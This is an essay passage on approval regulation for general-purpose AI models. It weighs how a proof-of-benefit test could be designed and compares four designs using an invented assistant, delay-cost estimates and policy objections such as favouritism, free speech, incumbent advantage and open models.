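A gradual rollout can also show that using a tool beats working without AI, which would satisfy a comparative rule in a field where few people use AI yet. It is much less useful for showing that a new model beats the last one. He and colleagues could not separate the effects of three model releases, and a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

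Nearly all of this evidence exists only because AI developers were free to release their models. If a rule had kept chatbots off the market in 2022 until someone proved their benefit, there would be no Danish pay records of chatbot users and no consumers who could say how much money they would accept to give chatbots up. An AI developer can arrange a gradual rollout with a few companies before a general release, but a short study may underestimate the benefit. By He and colleagues' main estimates, a study that ended soon after software developers got their AI tools would have missed most of the eventual gain.

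## What an approval test for a general-purpose model would have to specify

A law requiring proof of benefit would have to specify which product a developer must test, for which uses, against what alternative and for how long. Most of these are fairly easy to specify for a drug, because a pill stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy and its maker names the disease it is meant to treat. They are harder to specify for a general-purpose model, which keeps changing and comes with no list of uses.

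### How well frontier AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. The regulator can identify the product, which is a molecule, and the company responsible for it. Researchers know what can go wrong and how to measure it. Companies can't easily test or sell a drug in secret, because they must register trials and insurers pay only for recognised treatments. There are few enough companies for the regulator to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that frontier AI may not yet meet these conditions for catastrophic risks. A benefit test would face some, but not all, of the same obstacles.

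The product is hard to define because customers can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data, or build it into other software. People may then be using a version that the regulator never saw.

Responsibility is also spread more widely than it is for drugs. Few companies train frontier models, but many offer them to customers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. During 2025 the number of models on offer rose from 253 to 651, the number of organisations making them from 43 to 85, and the number of companies that run models for others from 27 to 90. A small firm that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model knows what the app is for, but often lacks the money for a trial and inside information about the model.

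Benefit is easier to measure than catastrophic risk. Nobody has a large sample of AI catastrophes, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Ordinary benefits appear or fail to appear millions of times a day, so researchers can use the same statistics as in a drug trial. Agreeing on which benefits count is harder than measuring them. The AI Now Institute found no consensus on what efficacy means for AI, and suspects that some kinds of AI would fail an efficacy test.

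Regulators see little of the testing that AI companies do. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, who watch hundreds of indicators at each large bank, and nothing comparable exists for AI. A drug company needs permission before it gives a new compound to people, so the FDA knows which trials it has started. A chatbot company can experiment on its users without permission, repeat the experiment many times and submit only the best result. A proof-of-benefit rule would therefore have to require companies to register each study before they begin it.

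Secret development, one of Carpenter and Ezell's main worries, matters much less for a benefit rule, which has to apply only when a company offers a product to the public. A hidden or stolen model can do great damage, but it has no customers who might not get the benefits they expect.

### Which product and which uses

Both chatbots in the Turkish school trial ran on GPT-4, but the one with ordinary settings harmed learning and the one that gave hints did not. A regulator that tested only GPT-4 could not have detected this difference. An approval test therefore has to cover the complete system a person uses, including the developer's instructions to the model and any connected tools.

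The AI Now Institute argues that FDA-style tests suit finished applications better than the base models they are built on. It would require developers to document base models, including their training data, so that others can evaluate the applications. It also suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for base models than drug law.

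But the most popular applications are general. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 84 percent of users used AI tools for information, 55 percent for practical guidance, 54 percent for writing and 40 percent for technical help. These four categories would cover most uses, but they are too broad to test. Practical guidance could mean how to cook rice or whether to go to hospital with chest pain. Narrower categories would be testable, but there would be hundreds of them.

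A sensible rule would be to choose which uses to test by how many people rely on the assistant for them, how much harm a bad answer could do, and how hard a bad answer is to notice. The regulator would have to choose, since a developer would pick the uses where benefit is easiest to prove.

### Compared with what, for whom and for how long

Whether a model passes can depend on what it is compared with. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or with no AI, and paid them by the task. Access to any of the models raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, because people finished sooner. Among the models, each year of progress cut the time per task by only 8 percent, which was barely statistically significant. People's work was no better with newer models, even though those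 models did better work unaided.

Most of these models would probably pass if they were compared with working without AI, but approval would depend on that 8 percent if they were compared with last year's model. Last year's model is usually the right comparison for a release decision, because most people will use it if the regulator says no. A school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor should instead compare it with a textbook or more time with a teacher.

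The rule must also specify whose outcomes count, since organisations often use AI in ways that affect other people. A landlord who sorts rental applications with an AI assistant saves time, but the assistant may reject people who would have been good tenants. A study of this use would have to measure both effects, and the law would have to specify whether the time saved can make up for wrongful rejections.

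The length of the trial is also a problem. A tutor's effect on exam results takes most of a school year to appear, but AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (Chilson, 2026).

One solution is to accept a short-term measure only after a longer trial has shown that it predicts the outcome people want. An unaided test a week after practice might predict examination results well enough, though the Turkish trial has shown that practice scores do not. Drug regulators rely heavily on such substitutes, and Carpenter and Ezell note that in some fields of medicine most or all new drugs are now approved on the basis of them.

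### When an update needs a new test

An approval test would have to specify which changes to a model require a new trial. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier, according to Demirer and colleagues. Developers would put off fixing known faults if every change needed a new trial, but if none did, a company could win approval for a good tutor and then swap in a cheaper model that gave pupils the answers. Developers would also be tempted to present large changes as small ones, as the case of the British toaster suggests.

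A workable rule could require developers to check that each update preserves whatever produced the benefit. Suppose a trial suggests that a tutor works because it makes pupils attempt each problem before it helps them. The developer could run every update through private test conversations to check that the tutor still does this. The check takes hours, and only an update that failed it or changed the teaching method would need another trial. Approval could also expire after, say, two years, in case the tutor had got worse in ways the check missed.

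### One assistant under four designs

An invented example shows how much the rule's design matters. A company is ready to release a general-purpose assistant that it will replace after a year. Compared with what people use now, the assistant is worth $50 million a month to people who write with it at work and $30 million a month across thousands of small uses. Pupils who copy its homework answers lose learning worth $10 million a month, and scammers use it to steal an extra $5 million a month. Its health advice may be worth $20 million a month or may do $100 million of harm a month, and finding out which takes a six-month trial. The net effect is therefore either a gain of $85 million a month or a loss of $35 million a month.

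Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) gives a detailed scheme for approving whole models, though it requires proof only of safety. The scheme follows the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft, and it covers any model whose planned training exceeds a set amount of computing.

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, forecasts how its abilities will develop and shows that its safety and security measures are in place. The regulator then authorises the training.
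2. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card that states the conditions of release and the developer's continuing duties.

Salvador acknowledges that writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments for them will be hard. Similar recent proposals also concern danger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill of December 2026, would require independent safety testing before use or deployment and would ban the most dangerous systems. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports on another plan to involve the government in testing.

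A legislature could turn Salvador's scheme into a benefit test by also requiring that the model's total gains exceed its total harms. The invented assistant would then stay off the market for six months. The regulator would approve it if the health advice helped and refuse it if the advice did harm. Approval would cover every unlisted use, including the homework copying, because the model's gains elsewhere would outweigh that harm. If the regulator refused, the public would lose access to a good writing tool as well as the bad health advice.

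Under use-by-use approval, the company applies for writing and health advice and leaves schoolwork off its list. If the law bars all unlisted uses, it stops the homework copying but also eliminates the $30 million a month from small uses. The company would have to recognise and refuse every unlisted request, which would make the assistant tiresome to use. If the law instead tolerates unlisted uses, as it tolerates off-label prescribing, approval for writing alone would in effect permit every other use. People could keep asking about their health even after the trial had shown that the answers were harmful.

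Under a provisional release, a tenth of the people who want the assistant, chosen by lottery, get it for six months, and the rest serve as the comparison group. The company must list what people use it for, so it can't leave out schoolwork. It must test the common and risky uses and block or redesign any that fail. Unlisted uses can continue unless evidence turns up against them.

Because regulators find it hard to withdraw a product, permission should lapse automatically if the results don't arrive, as in Germany's provisional scheme for health apps. This design would still not measure the fraud, because its victims are outside the trial. People who lose the lottery can use another chatbot, which would also blur the comparison.

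If the rule covered only claims, the company would release the assistant at once, run one study of office writing and advertise the result. It would make no claims about health or schoolwork. The rule would catch only false advertising, and people could still use the assistant for purposes the company hadn't listed, good or bad.

The table gives the net gain over the assistant's twelve-month life, leaving out the cost of the trials. It assumes that use-by-use approval bars unlisted uses and that the company can block the uses that fail under provisional release.

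| Design | If the health advice helps | If the health advice harms |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole model | $510 million | $0 |
| Approval use by use | $390 million | $270 million |
| Provisional release to a tenth of users | $621 million | $429 million |
| Claims rule only | $1,020 million | −$420 million |

For example, provisional release produces a tenth of $85 million a month for the first six months, or $51 million in total. After the company stops the homework copying, the release produces $95 million a month for the other six months, or $570 million. With these figures, provisional release beats a claims rule if the health advice is more than about 32 percent likely to be harmful. If the company could not block a failed use, provisional release would either produce $561 million or lose $21 million, which is close to the results of approving the whole model.

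Provisional release loses value mostly by withholding writing help, whose benefit nobody doubted. The company could instead release the assistant to everyone and use the lottery only for health and schoolwork help. The result would be $1,026 million if the health advice helps and $834 million if it harms, better than the claims rule in both cases. This depends on software that can reliably tell a health question from an office memo. The software would make mistakes, but it would only have to identify a few sensitive uses instead of thousands of permitted ones.

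### What delay would cost

A rule that held back every new model would have a much larger effect. Let B be the yearly value of AI to its users, g the rate at which that value grows, and d the delay in years. If all the growth comes from new models, a delay leaves users with the value they would otherwise have had d years earlier, which is B × e^(−gd). The yearly loss is

B × (1 − e^(−gd)).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the value to American consumers at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $183 billion a year in July 2026. That makes B $183 billion and g the natural logarithm of 183 ÷ 116, or 0.456. A six-month delay would then cost $37 billion a year.

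That figure is too high, because value can grow without new models. Value rose by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026. About $31 billion of this came from a higher value per user, $20 billion from additional users at the old value, and $5 billion from the two combined, based on the survey's numbers. Since March, new users have accounted for all the growth. Over the full year, roughly half the growth came from a higher value per user. Some of that half must have come from people learning to use the tools better, though new models probably also attracted some of the new users.

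Business customers don't always move to the newest model. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that older models on OpenRouter often kept their users when newer ones arrived, even though switching was easy. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's Sonnet models mainly took demand from earlier Sonnet models, while some other releases seemed to add demand. Customers used models near the frontier for programming but much less capable ones for translation.

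Merali's trial allows a lower estimate. AI would save 11.2 minutes on a task that took 25 minutes without it. A year of model progress would raise that saving by about 10 percent, to 12.3 minutes, which gives a g of 0.094. The table shows the yearly loss under each assumption. The 30-day row matches the longest review period under the June 2026 executive order.

| Delay to every new model | All growth comes from new models (g = 0.456) | Half does (g = 0.228) | Growth as in Merali's trial (g = 0.094) |
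|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $6.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 6 months | $37 billion | $20 billion | $8 billion |
| 1 year | $67 billion | $37 billion | $16 billion |

The last column is probably too low for current models. Merali's participants did short tasks in a plain chat window, but the best agents can now complete many of the much longer freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. All three columns leave out AI's value to businesses and any harm the wait would prevent.

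Consumers would thus lose 5 to 20 percent of the value they get from AI if its release were delayed by six months. To make up for that, testing would have to raise the value of the AI they eventually received by 5 to 26 percent. It might well do so for tutoring or medical advice, where a bad product can be worse than none, but probably not for office writing.

Users would lose far less if only one company's model were held back, because they could use a rival's. A developer's lost sales also would not measure its users' losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, a small fraction of the value they found in the United States alone.

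### Lost uses and cautious officials

Chilson argues that requiring approval would delay many safe and valuable uses because of a few dangerous ones. AI can match patients to clinical trials, find security holes and help doctors read scans, and delaying a model would delay all of these uses at once. The example of the invented assistant supports this objection when the whole model needs approval, because users lose six months of writing help while a question about health advice is settled. The objection is much weaker against a rule that restricts only the uses in doubt.

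Chilson also insists that any safety evaluation count the benefits lost to delay, such as lives that faster diagnosis could have saved. That is a reason to measure those benefits, though not necessarily before release.

Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance fears that a cautious agency might refuse any model that gives professional advice, to avoid upsetting licensing boards and industry groups (*Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, Washington Examiner, 2026). The law could guard against this by specifying in advance what a model's advice should be compared with. For a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, a chatbot's legal advice should be compared with no advice or a web search. Requiring it to match a good law firm would protect lawyers more than tenants.

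### Political favouritism and free speech

The June 2026 executive order made the government's review of new models voluntary, but *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, describes what followed as much like licensing. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using them. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down, and Fable did not return until weeks later, after private negotiations. OpenAI also delayed a model, reportedly at the White House's request.

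Londoño objects that no outsider knew what had made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The order's benchmarks are classified, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Londoño expects any licensing agency to punish companies out of political favour, but concedes that a process set up by Congress would at least require published reasons and allow appeals. Stan reports that the Senate draft of September 2026 would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court.

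However, courts can't do much with a vague standard, and "benefit" is vaguer than "danger". An official who dislikes a company can find the benefits of its model insufficient, much as Norway's ministry did with a maize it considered unethical. A narrow test leaves less room for this because its result can be measured, such as whether pupils who use a tutor do better on an unaided examination. The risk of favouritism is therefore greatest under a social rule for whole models and smallest under a claims rule.

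An approval requirement would also be much harder to defend against a free-speech challenge than a ban on misleading advertisements, because the American constitution does not protect false commercial claims. Chilson compares approval of a text-generating tool to a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication, which American courts seldom allow. How far a chatbot's output counts as protected speech is unsettled, but a law that kept a model from the public until officials found its answers beneficial would be especially open to challenge. The AI Now Institute suggests, though, that controls on the sale of AI products may raise fewer free-speech problems than controls on their marketing.

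### The advantage to large firms

Start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers often can't hire lawyers or survive a delayed launch as big companies can, so Chilson expects an approval requirement to protect incumbents. When the FDA relaxed its rules for medical devices, the least experienced companies gained most, which supports this view.

The burden would fall mainly on small firms that build applications. For developers of frontier models, a $5 million trial is small compared with the cost of training, which *Certified Safe* put at over $100 million in 2024. A rule could exempt firms below a certain number of users, since a product with few users can't do much harm or supply enough participants for a large trial. Government could also pay for shared trials, so that every maker of an algebra tutor that gives hints could rely on one good study of the method.

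### Open and foreign models

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and others work in countries that would not adopt the rule. Open models on OpenRouter cost about 90 percent less than closed ones of similar ability but account for less than 30 percent of use, according to Demirer and colleagues. Most customers there are evidently willing to pay more for something other than ability. But if a regulator kept the newest closed models off the market for a year, many would have good reason to switch to open models that nobody had tested.

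The regulator could control some open models through the companies that run them, since most customers rent access instead of owning the computers needed to run the models themselves. More than 20 companies offer some of these models, so the regulator would have to deal with each company or hold the marketplace responsible. It could do little about a person who downloads a model and runs it at home.

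Such leaks would weaken a benefit rule less than they would a safety rule. A single copy of a model that helps someone make a weapon can cause a disaster, while a useless AI tutor mostly harms the family that uses it. A benefit rule could work acceptably if it covered the products that schools, hospitals and most households use.

Carpenter and Ezell add that strict countries do not always lose out to lax ones. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation but moved towards the American standard. However, a drug company has to ship its pills through customs and persuade doctors to prescribe them, while anyone with an internet connection can use a foreign chatbot the day it is released.
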